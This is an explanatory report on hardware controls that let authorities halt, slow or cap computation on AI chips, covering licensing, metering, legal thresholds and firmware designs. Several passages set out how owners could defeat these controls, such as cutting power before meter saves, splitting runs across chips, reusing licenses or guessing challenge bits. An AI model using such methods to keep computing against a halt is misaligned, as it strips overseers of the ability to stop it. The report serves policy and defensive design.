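# Verifying that hardware controls on AI chips can halt or cap computation

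## Hardware controls on AI chips and what they are meant to do

Hardware-enabled compute controls are features of an AI chip that stop or slow it unless an authority, such as the chip's maker, a national regulator or a treaty body, keeps renewing permission for it to run. They are one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into a chip or its firmware (its lowest layer of software) that reports on, limits or blocks the chip's use. Some of these mechanisms only report. For example, a chip can reply to signals from servers in known places, and the delay in its replies shows the maximum distance it could be from them. Compute controls are more ambitious because they are meant to guarantee that chips have stopped, run below some speed, or perform no more than a set amount of work, even when the owner would rather carry on.

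### Chips, clusters and the measurement of computation

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, chiefly the multiplications and additions that make up a neural network, the type of program behind modern AI. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100. Training a leading model on one chip would take too long, so developers link thousands of chips by fast connections into a cluster that works on a single job. The cluster sits in a data center, a building that supplies power, cooling and network access. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as a typical scale for training a leading model, and describes data centers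 then under construction that would hold hundreds of thousands of chips and cost billions of dollars.

The usual unit of AI computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures work. FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second, measures speed, and the two differ as miles differ from miles per hour. An H100 runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s when each number takes up 16 bits, and analysts use that rate as a yardstick, the H100-equivalent, for comparing other chips. The work a cluster does is then a simple product:

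work (FLOP) = number of chips × speed of each chip (FLOP/s) × time (seconds)

A cluster of 100,000 H100s with a combined speed of 10^20 FLOP/s can perform 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A single H100 would need about 3,200 years to do the same computation.

A real training run would take longer than eleven and a half days, because 10^15 FLOP/s is the chip's peak speed, which it reaches only when every arithmetic unit is constantly busy. In practice, units sit idle while waiting for data from memory or another chip, and machines fail and need restarting. If the achieved speed were 40 percent of the peak, the same job would take 29 days. Better software can raise the achieved speed, and an operator under a limit has every reason to write it, but no software can push the chip past its peak. A worst-case bound, meaning the most computation possible under stated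 assumptions whatever the operator does, must therefore be calculated from the peak speed. Both this bound and any speed limit must also state the number format, because an H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

### Why chips are a point of control

Training a model takes data, algorithms and computation. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects that a seller or a government can withhold. O'Gara and colleagues base their case on this difference. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large training runs can be detected because they draw a great deal of power in one place, and that operations can be counted, so a rule can refer to a definite quantity.

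The chips also come from few firms. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential manufacturing machines. O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that, as of 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced (0.00025 percent) were high-end data center AI chips. A rule aimed at these chips could leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

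A control inside the chip can keep working after the chip is sold, when sales restrictions become hard to enforce. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an example. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The exporter and the US Commerce Department had no reliable way of knowing where the chips had gone. If the chips had needed a new license every month, the smuggler would also have had to obtain the licenses.

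Controlling AI through chips still has weaknesses. As algorithms improve, a given capability takes less computation, so a limit that prevents it today may not prevent it in a few years. Ansari also argues that the concentration of chip manufacturing is temporary, and that it may last about as long as engineers would need to develop the controls and deploy them widely.

### Signatures, firmware, secure boot and attestation

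Proposals for compute controls rely on four techniques that are already common in phones and servers.

A public-key signature shows who issued a digital message. The issuer computes it with a secret number called the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but cannot forge a new one. A chip that stores a regulator's public key in permanent memory can therefore check whether a license is genuine without a network connection.

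Firmware is the software that starts a chip and manages its clock, power and memory, at a lower level than the programs a user runs. Because the maker can usually update firmware after selling the chip, some designers would put a license check there, so that it could also cover chips already in use.

Secure boot protects the firmware. When the chip powers on, a small program fixed in the silicon checks the maker's signature on the firmware, and the chip starts only if the signature is valid. Apple's phones and laptops have this kind of protection, which CNAS credits with helping to deter theft.

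Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its own identity, firmware and state. According to Nvidia, a program collects measurements from its recent data center chips, which sign them with a key that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia server then compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The service covers Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A chip that fails the check keeps computing unless another mechanism intervenes.

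### Where the idea came from and what people want it for

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China. In the same document it asked for proposals for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the restrictions. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from two reports published in January 2024. In one, from the US research organization RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues examined hardware features that might justify such exemptions. The other, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), outlined a hardened security module for every high-performance data center chip. The module would block the chip from working unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating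 license. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate hardware security.

Later designs differed in where the control sits and what it is for. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposed offline licensing, in which a signed permission lets one chip do a set amount of work or run for a set time, and argued that a firmware update could add this to some existing chips within a year. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, proposed more flexible on-chip guarantees, called flexHEG, for use in international governance.

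Export control was the first use and is still the one that legislators discuss most. Protection against theft works on the same principle, because a stolen chip is worth much less if it stops when its license lapses. An emergency stop is a newer idea. A US bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful AI models to be throttled or shut down (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). A control on the chips would be one way to carry out such an order. The most demanding use is an international limit on training. Ansari cites a proposal for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine caps on FLOP with offline licensing and registries of chips.

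These are different engineering problems. A company worried about theft can accept a stop that takes effect weeks later, but in an emergency all of the harm could happen in those weeks. The opponents also differ. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and observes that makers do not typically design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. A thief reselling hardware may give up at the first obstacle, whereas a government that has decided to break a treaty can assign a laboratory to defeat the control. So a control that adequately protects chips in a warehouse could still be useless for verifying an international agreement.

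### Computation thresholds in law

Two laws already impose duties on AI developers based on how much computation they use to train a model. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page as of July 2026, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then meet additional obligations, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The Commission can change this threshold as technology develops.

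California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which dates from September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review. California counts "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU text mentions only floating-point ones, so read literally, training in an integer format would count toward California's threshold but not the EU's.

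At peak speed, the cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the EU threshold in about 28 hours and the Californian one in 11.5 days. At 40 percent of peak, it would take about 3 days and 29 days, respectively. Crossing either threshold is legal but brings duties for the developer. No chip slows down or stops when this happens, and no instrument on the chip reports it to the regulator. Ansari points out that the European rule depends on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. A tamper-resistant meter, an on-chip counter that records use, could provide that check.

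### What exists in 2026

Intel On Demand was the nearest commercial precedent for a licensed chip. Intel sold server processors with some circuits switched off, and customers could pay for a license to activate them. The program covered the fourth and fifth generations of Intel's Xeon line, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the Xeon 6 that followed did not include it. Intel archived the program's public code repository in November 2025, which Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* describes as a sign that development has ended. The program showed that a large chipmaker can ship a processor whose functions depend on a license issued after the sale. It is weak evidence for anything more, because the processors were general-purpose and the license added features that customers wanted, while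 a compute control has to switch off a chip's main function against the customer's wishes.

No AI chip publicly known to be on sale in 2026 has a license-based stop. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia flatly denies that its products have one and argues that such features should never exist, because they would give hackers a single point from which to disable important systems. For the industry as a whole, the best evidence is Ansari's April 2026 survey, which rates 20 mechanisms by their most advanced publicly documented state. Ansari rates on-chip metering, which offline licenses need if they are to expire after a set amount of work, as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The survey would miss any feature a maker had kept secret, but such a feature could hardly serve as a public guarantee.

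Tracking has advanced much further. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reports on the condition of data center chips and uses attestation to check their integrity. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the software to verify which chips they hold and where. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would also require chipmakers to track location and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But the software is read-only, so Nvidia could not turn off chips that it found had been smuggled to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location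 tracking for AI GPUs*.

Some of the parts for a working control are already on the market. Ansari, drawing on the RAND report, notes that the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and power use, and that designers could add logic to enforce a maximum set by a license. This would be the cheapest of the metering designs in the survey. Ansari also considers it the weakest against a determined opponent, because the counters are there for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware.

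## The difference between stopping, slowing and capping total computation

An order to "shut down" a cluster could mean that its chips must stop, that they must slow down, or that they may finish a fixed amount of work and no more. A control that can do one of these things may be unable to do the others. One formula separates them. In any period of length t, a chip's computation C(t) obeys

C(t) ≤ B + r·t

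Here B is the allowance, in FLOP, that the chip has saved up when the period begins, and r is the additional computation it may do per second, in FLOP/s. The chip also cannot exceed its peak speed, about 10^15 FLOP/s for an H100, however large its allowance.

### Halt, rate cap and total cap

A chip is halted when it performs no covered computation, meaning none of the kinds that the rule restricts. This requires r = 0 and B to be spent or void. An authority that refuses to issue new licenses sets r to zero but leaves B unchanged. An H100 with 30 days of full-speed work left on its license could still perform 2.6×10^21 FLOP. Withholding licenses therefore halts a chip only when its allowance runs out, unless the authority can also cancel what the chip already holds.

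A rate cap limits computation per second, so it fixes r. If the chip can save unused allowance, however, r limits only its average speed. For example, an H100 capped at 1 percent of its peak could sit idle for 30 days and then run at full speed for about seven hours. A strict speed limit therefore also requires B to stay close to zero.

A total cap limits the computation summed over a period. It sets r = 0 and fixes B at the start, and the operator may use B as fast as the chip can run. If the cap renews each year, an operator could use one year's allowance in late December and the next year's in early January, doing twice the capped amount of computation in a short period.

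| Guarantee | r | B | Most that one H100 can do in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Rate cap at 1 percent of peak | 10^13 FLOP/s | 0 | 3.2×10^20 FLOP, at a steady pace |
| Total cap of one day's peak work | 0 | 8.6×10^19 FLOP | 8.6×10^19 FLOP, possibly all on the first day |

A rate cap cannot replace a total cap, because the total, r·t, keeps growing for as long as the chip runs. A total cap allows full speed until the allowance is gone, so it can replace neither a rate cap nor an emergency stop. A halted chip satisfies every cap while the halt lasts, but the halt also ends all the uses that a cap would have permitted, and once the authority lifts the halt, nothing limits what the chip does next.

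*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues against building AI that outperforms people at everything, proposes capping both total computation and speed. Training a model could use at most 10^27 FLOP, to limit how capable it becomes. Running it (inference) could use at most 10^20 FLOP/s, to limit how fast it operates. A system running at that speed would perform 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days, so the speed limit alone would not stop anyone from exceeding the training limit.

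Aguirre's training limit applies to a model, whereas a meter on a chip counts what that chip does. Aguirre counts data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any larger model whose outputs the model learned from, but not discarded trial models. A chip's meter would include the discarded trials and miss any work done on other chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that an operator could evade caps on individual chips by splitting a large run into smaller tasks. To keep a cluster of 100,000 H100s below 10^26 FLOP, for example, an authority could allow each chip 10^21 FLOP. An operator who added another 100,000 chips with the same allowance could do twice as much computation. One remedy, proposed in Petrie and colleagues' work on flexible on-chip guarantees, is for each chip to pass on a signed receipt with its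 results, so that the receipts add up to the computation behind the finished model.

### What a full guarantee specifies

A guarantee that chips will stop can be verified only if it specifies which chips and workloads it covers, which adversary it must withstand, how long it applies and with what confidence it holds.

A control built into certain chips gives a guarantee about those chips only. Even if it works perfectly, it cannot support the claim that a country has stopped training large models, because the country may have other chips. The guarantee resembles an item-specific agreement in nuclear inspection, which covers only the items it lists. The IAEA, the agency that verifies that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, also works under comprehensive agreements, which cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material the state has failed to declare.

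In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish between restricting training, inference and post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a finished product. They argue that restrictions have to focus on inference if a dangerous model already exists. A meter that counts clock cycles cannot distinguish these activities, so halting only training requires another way to recognize it.

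Ansari's scale for adversaries has three levels: commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states. The period needs a starting point as well as a length. It could start when something goes wrong, when an official gives the order, or when the last license expires, and a cluster can do a great deal of work between those moments. On confidence, the IAEA acknowledges that it cannot provide absolute assurance, and no chipmaker could either.

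A guarantee with all five parts might read: "For 90 days, starting one hour after the order, no H100 on the attached register will perform any operation except license checks, even if its owner has a well-equipped laboratory. There is a 95 percent probability that at most ten chips will break this rule." A regulator could ask for evidence on each part.

### Detection and deterrence

A guarantee limits what the chips can do, detection reveals what they have done, and deterrence gives the owner a reason not to misuse them. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the difference to taxation, where an employer who withholds tax from wages prevents underpayment and an auditor finds it afterwards.

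IAEA inspection relies mostly on detection and deterrence. According to the agency's safeguards glossary, inspections deter states "through the risk of early detection", and the strength of this effect is "essentially non-quantifiable". Deterrence may well keep most owners honest, but it cannot count towards a worst-case bound, because nobody can quantify it and the bound must hold whatever the operator does.

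Detecting tampering can help cap total computation if the timing of detection is known. Ansari argues that AI hardware should aim for tamper-evident assurance on the IAEA's model, in which inspectors can see that someone has interfered with a chip, because absolute tamper-proofing is unrealistic. That is probably right as engineering, but it means a chip can keep computing after its control is bypassed. If inspectors visit every 30 days, a bypassed H100 could perform 2.6×10^21 FLOP before anyone notices, plus whatever it computes before the authorities seize or disconnect it. Without a fixed inspection schedule and response time, there is no upper limit on that computation.

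### Hard cases

Suppose an authority slows 100,000 H100s to 1 percent of their peak speed, as one RAND design would do to chips without a license. Their combined speed falls from 10^20 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Over a year of about 3.2×10^7 seconds, they could still perform

100,000 × 10^13 FLOP/s × 3.2×10^7 s ≈ 3×10^25 FLOP

This is three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the training computation of well-known models, including an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and a reported 3.8×10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. At peak efficiency, the slowed cluster could match GPT-4's training computation in eight months. At 40 percent of its permitted speed, it would still pass the EU threshold within a year.

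Slowing all AI development would make long, slow runs more worthwhile. When chips, software and budgets improve quickly, a run that starts later with better resources can overtake a long one. Rahman calculates that runs longer than about four and a half months are not worthwhile at current growth rates, but that limit rises to 740 days with the lower rates Rahman assumes under a strict treaty. In that time the slowed cluster could perform 6.4×10^25 FLOP, almost as much as the estimated 6.6×10^25 for GPT-5. The total would be the same if the authority ordered a halt and 1 percent of the chips escaped it, because 1,000 H100s at full speed do as much work as 100,000 at 1 percent.

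Whether a chip is halted depends on whether its owner could use it for covered work, not on whether it is idle or drawing power. A chip that is switched on but idle is not halted if it has an unspent allowance, because the operator could start it at any moment. A halted chip may still draw power and run the firmware that waits for a new license. Cutting the power is one way to avoid this ambiguity. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes states switching off or disconnecting their chips and letting inspectors from rival states confirm it, but treats this as a last resort because it also ends the economic benefits of running existing models.

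A halted training run can later continue from its last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the unfinished model. Developers save checkpoints regularly because large clusters often break down. Rahman cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures in 54 days of training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, or roughly one every three hours. A government-ordered halt therefore delays a run without limiting its eventual size. A cap on total computation would limit it, provided that the meter keeps its count through the interruption. If the count returned to zero at each restart, an operator who paused three times could use the full allowance four times.

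In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. The company's own staff enforced the halt, which applied only to certain workloads and did not limit what the chips could do. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), under the company's new procedures, monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform up to 3.6×10^23 FLOP in the hour these steps can take.

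Copied models are harder to stop. A halt on covered chips can prevent a model from being finished, but once someone has copied the model to other chips, the copy can keep running even if every covered chip halts. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster, but Barnett notes that a few chips are enough to run the finished model. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. Deleting the original does not help much, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines, and nobody has yet found a way to prove to an outsider that all of them are gone.

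### Why a limit on FLOP is not a limit on capability

Algorithms and data keep improving, so researchers also measure effective compute, which is the computation performed multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. Hardware controls on a chip can limit the computation performed but do not affect the gain in efficiency.

Estimates of the gain differ by an order of magnitude across the earlier studies from which Tadepalli (2026) takes the rate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. For pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, Rahman uses a threefold improvement each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all of training, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually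 be 60× per Year* estimates about sixtyfold for developers catching up with a capability that someone else has already reached. Few developers publish their training computation, so all these numbers are based on little data, and threefold is best read as a cautious figure for pretraining alone.

Even if software efficiency improves only threefold a year, a cap weakens quickly. To hold capability to what 10^25 FLOP allows today, a regulator would have to lower the limit to 3.7×10^23 FLOP after three years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the limit would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP. For the 100,000 slowed H100s, three years of threefold gains would have the same effect as raising their speed cap from 1 percent to 27 percent. A true halt does not weaken in this way, because even very efficient software needs some computation to run.

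Caps might themselves slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured gain to a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Developers who could not scale up would miss the larger gains. However, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, far below any run that a regulator would care about. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. A cap on computation would not stop developers from improving their data.

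Developers can also get more from a model after training by using more computation when it runs, which is called inference. A model that works longer on each question, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can match one that had more training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 with enough extra inference. Neither the EU threshold nor the American reporting rule that preceded it counted inference. One advantage of measuring at the hardware is that a meter on the chip would count it.

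Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than any earlier model. Aguirre would let an international agency make similar reductions. Both plans require chips whose limits the authority can tighten after sale, because a limit fixed in the silicon would be out of date within a year or two.

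## How a chip that needs a license stops working

A licensed chip stops when its license runs out, without anyone sending it an order. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), the reason for this design is that no one can reliably get an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. An owner could block a stop signal by unplugging a cable, but would still need a new license to keep computing. Engineers call this design a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep holding down.

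The drawback is that a chip also stops when a license fails to arrive for an innocent reason. Petrie suggests making licenses last for days, which would give operators time to repair a broken connection, and keeping satellite links or couriers as backups. But a longer license also lets a chip run longer after the authority decides to stop it.

### License, meter and throttling action

O'Gara and colleagues, following the RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, divide a licensing scheme into three parts: a license, a meter, and a throttling action. The license is a signed file that specifies how much work the chip may do. The meter records how much it has done. The throttling action takes effect when the licensed amount is used up. The chip may shut down, slow down, or lose a single ability, such as fast memory transfer. Secure boot is an extreme throttling action with no meter, since a chip with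 unsigned firmware does not start.

An owner who can forge licenses, freeze the meter or disconnect the throttle can use the chip without limit, even if the other two parts work perfectly. The license is the easiest of the three to secure, because standard cryptography already protects against forged and copied messages. The meter and the throttle are harder to secure because they are circuits in a building that the owner controls.

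Because the chip can check a license without a network connection, an owner can simply email the regulator a list of chip numbers and get a batch of license files back. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the files could also be delivered on physical media. For data centers that keep their machines off the internet, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests data diodes, which pass data in only one direction, so that licenses could enter and nothing could leave by the same path.

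### What the meter counts

RAND's list of quantities to meter, which O'Gara and colleagues reproduce, includes running time, energy, arithmetic operations and several kinds of data transfer. These quantities differ in how tightly metering them limits computation.

| Quantity | What it tracks | Weakness as a limit on computation |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip's circuits have been running | Charges the same for a busy cycle and an idle one |
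| Arithmetic operations | The multiplications and additions themselves | Needs a counter for every number format |
| Memory traffic | Movement of model weights, intermediate results and training data | Operations per byte depend on how the program is written |
| Energy | How hard the chip is working | Operations per joule depend on the number format and the program |
| Elapsed time | The calendar | Needs a trustworthy clock that runs while the chip is unplugged |

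Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, chooses to measure a chip's use in clock cycles, the ticks that pace its circuits. Every AI chip can already count them, and the count closely tracks running time, which is simple to write rules about. A chip probably also has several clocks, so comparing their counts could expose tampering.

Counting cycles also gives a simple upper limit on computation. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s with a 2 GHz clock performs at most 5×10^5 FLOP per cycle, so a license for N cycles permits at most 5×10^5 × N FLOP. Changing the clock speed doesn't change this limit, because operations and cycles change in the same proportion. The figure per cycle has to come from the fastest number format the rule covers. For an H100 working on 8-bit numbers, it would be about 10^6 FLOP.

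Counting operations directly would be fairer to an operator whose chips spend much of their time waiting for data. However, AI chips can multiply matrices in integer units as well as floating-point ones, so a meter attached only to the floating-point units would miss a model that runs on integers. Memory traffic is an even looser limit, because programmers can change how much work the chip does on each byte it fetches. It is more useful for showing what kind of work the chips are doing. For instance, heavy traffic between chips is a sign of training or inference spread over many chips.

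Energy is more useful as a check on another meter than as the limit itself. Petrie and Aarne point out that power readings are hard to falsify without physically modifying the hardware. Elapsed time is the only one of these quantities that lets a license carry an expiry date, so the license cannot be saved for later. But the clock needs a battery and constant correction for temperature and pressure, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner might slow it by changing its surroundings or interfering with its power supply.

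A usage meter must also keep its count when the power goes off, unless the chip forfeits its remaining licensed use. The counters on today's AI chips can't do this job, because users can reset them at will. Permanent memory is slow to write and wears out, so a chip cannot save every operation as it happens. If it saved the count once an hour, with no other safeguard, an operator who always cut the power after 59 minutes would never have any use recorded. An H100 could do 3.5×10^18 FLOP in each unrecorded period. O'Gara and colleagues suggest two remedies. A capacitor could hold enough charge to save the count as the power fails, or the chip could add a fixed amount to the count at every start. If that amount is at least an hour's use, cutting the power before the hourly save would raise the count by more than the operator's actual use.

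### A license check in the firmware

Petrie's 2024 design is the simplest that anyone has described in detail. A license contains a number of clock cycles, the identity number of the chip it is for, and a serial number of its own, and the regulator signs the whole file. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. At 2 GHz that is 5.8 days of running, or at most 5×10^20 FLOP on an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. The chip then goes through these steps:

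1. Secure boot checks the maker's signature on the firmware. The licensing code and the regulator's public key are both part of the firmware, so this one signature protects them both.
2. The firmware looks in permanent memory for a license. It accepts one only if the chip's identity number matches, the serial number is higher than that of any license used before, the allowance is a sensible number (not a negative one, for example), and the regulator's signature is valid.
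3. If no license passes, the chip sends an error message requesting one and performs no computation.
4. If a license passes, the chip records its serial number as used and then adds the licensed cycles to the meter.
5. The meter falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

The identity number prevents an owner from using one license on many chips, and the serial number prevents the owner from using it repeatedly on the same chip. The order of the two actions in step 4 also matters. If the power fails between them, the owner loses a license. If the order were reversed, the same failure would let the owner use the license again.

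In this version the meter loses its count when the chip loses power, so every shutdown erases the rest of the current license. This is safe for the regulator but inconvenient for the operator, and it uses up the scarce memory in which the chip records serial numbers. That memory can't be ordinary flash, because an owner could copy its contents before using a license and write them back afterwards. Petrie proposes using spare eFuses, tiny links on the chip that can change state only once, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them free.

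The number of free eFuses sets a lower limit on the length of a license. If each license uses up one eFuse, a chip with 100 free can accept 100 licenses in its life. To cover five years of continuous running, those licenses would have to last 18 days each on average, and each would allow an H100 to perform up to 1.6×10^21 FLOP. With only ten free eFuses, each license would have to last six months. Every restart forfeits one license and uses up another, so restarts increase the minimum length. Petrie could not establish from public documents how many free eFuses the H100 has.

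To get around the shortage, the chip could generate a request containing random data at each start and have the regulator sign it. A reply to an old request would not match a new request, so the chip would not need to remember which licenses it had used. But every restart would require a message to the regulator and a reply.

Petrie ranks firmware verification and rollback protection as essential to the design. Secure permanent memory is also essential unless the chip requests a new license at every start. Rollback protection guards against an owner loading older firmware that the maker signed before licensing existed. The chip keeps a minimum version number that can only go up. Attestation, duplicate meters and packaging that shows signs of tampering are desirable. Attestation could prove to the regulator that the minimum version has risen on chips customers already have. Nvidia's product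 brief for the H100 lists secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip also has secure memory, since it has to store the minimum version number somewhere.

That makes a firmware version plausible on existing chips but does not prove that the chips would stop. The halt is the least developed part of the design. Petrie does not specify which circuit would halt the chip, and writes only that defenses against disabling it "will depend on the implementation". The firmware must also compare the meter with the allowance often. A check every second would let an H100 overshoot by no more than 10^15 FLOP, but a program that kept the check from running could overshoot without limit. Petrie proposes tying the check to an operation that the chip has to perform frequently. An attacker might also interfere with the wires that feed the meter. Comparing several meters would make this harder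 if a mismatch had a consequence, such as canceling the rest of the license.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version would take six. The task looked easier than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia added to some chips in 2021, because the firmware would not have to recognize any particular kind of work. Nobody had published a working prototype by Ansari's survey two years later. The obstacle may be as much commercial as technical, since only the chip's maker can sign its firmware, and Nvidia opposes such features.

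### Slowing down to 1 percent

RAND's version of offline licensing throttles the chip less severely. According to Ansari, a GPU whose license has expired drops to 1 percent of its computational performance, whereas Petrie's chip would do nothing until someone supplied a license.

The owner of a slowed chip could still start it, test it and perhaps rescue data from it, and a license that lapsed by mistake would do less damage. Petrie and Aarne consider a similar idea, a minimum level of performance that no later rule could take away. They find the level hard to choose, because the authority loses much of its control if it is too high, and it reassures nobody if it is too low. A flaw in the code for the minimum level would also be impossible to fix without the owner's cooperation, because the code is meant to be impossible to change remotely.

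RAND likened its scheme to Intel On Demand. The two are most alike in their licenses, because Intel offered a usage-based version in which customers paid only when they used the extra capabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative*. But Intel locked only extra features, such as the compression and encryption circuits that HotHardware lists.

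### Thousands of switches on one chip

A firmware check gives an attacker a single weak point to target. Petrie's 2025 design replaces the check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered across the chip. Each block has its own license and meter, and controls a small but essential task. Petrie's minimal example is a switch that routes data packets left if the first bit of their address is 0 and right if it is 1.

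When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero, so the chip starts halted. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, as a challenge. The chip collects the challenges and the owner passes them to the authorizer. If the authorizer approves, it signs each one with its private key and sends the signatures back. Each block checks its signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid for the block's current challenge, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. It subtracts one for each operation it performs, and at zero it stops working. Packets then no longer get through, and any computation that depends on them fails.

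Each license answers a fresh challenge, so the block does not have to keep a record of old licenses, and the limited number of eFuses is no longer a problem. The only key on the chip is public, so there is no secret for an owner to extract. To bypass the licensing, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits next to them.

The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 to cover the rest of the block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Their share of the chip's area could be somewhat larger, because much of an H100 is memory, which packs transistors more densely than logic, but it would still be small.

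Petrie also calculates the chance that a new challenge matches an old one, which would let an owner reuse a recorded license. Petrie gives the number of past licenses as 36×10^12, but the stated factors (a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses a day for five years) multiply to 3.65×10^12. The printed figure would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. Using the smaller number lowers the chance of a match from about 10^-25 to 10^-26, which strengthens Petrie's argument. Even if an owner drew a new challenge every second for five years on a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the chance of any match would be less than one in a million.

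This depends on the challenges being random. If a fault or an attack left only 40 of the 128 bits unpredictable, there would be about 10^12 possible challenges, fewer than the number of licenses already issued, so old licenses would start to work again. Petrie therefore suggests combining several sources of randomness and adding some blocks that use a counter instead.

Another of Petrie's variants does not rely on cryptography, which someone might break. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each challenge specifies 50 of them that a valid license must contain. Petrie assumes that after five years an owner has seen half of the secret bits and must guess about 25 of the 50. At one guess per second, trying all 2^25 possibilities takes about a year. By chance, however, some challenges specify mostly bits that the owner has already seen, and about one in 300 would leave 15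 or fewer to guess. If the owner could discard challenges until one of these appeared, and the block then kept that challenge while the owner guessed, trying every possibility would take at most about nine hours. The attack would have to succeed on block after block, and a longer delay between guesses would slow it down, but a guarantee should not rely on the one-year estimate as it stands.

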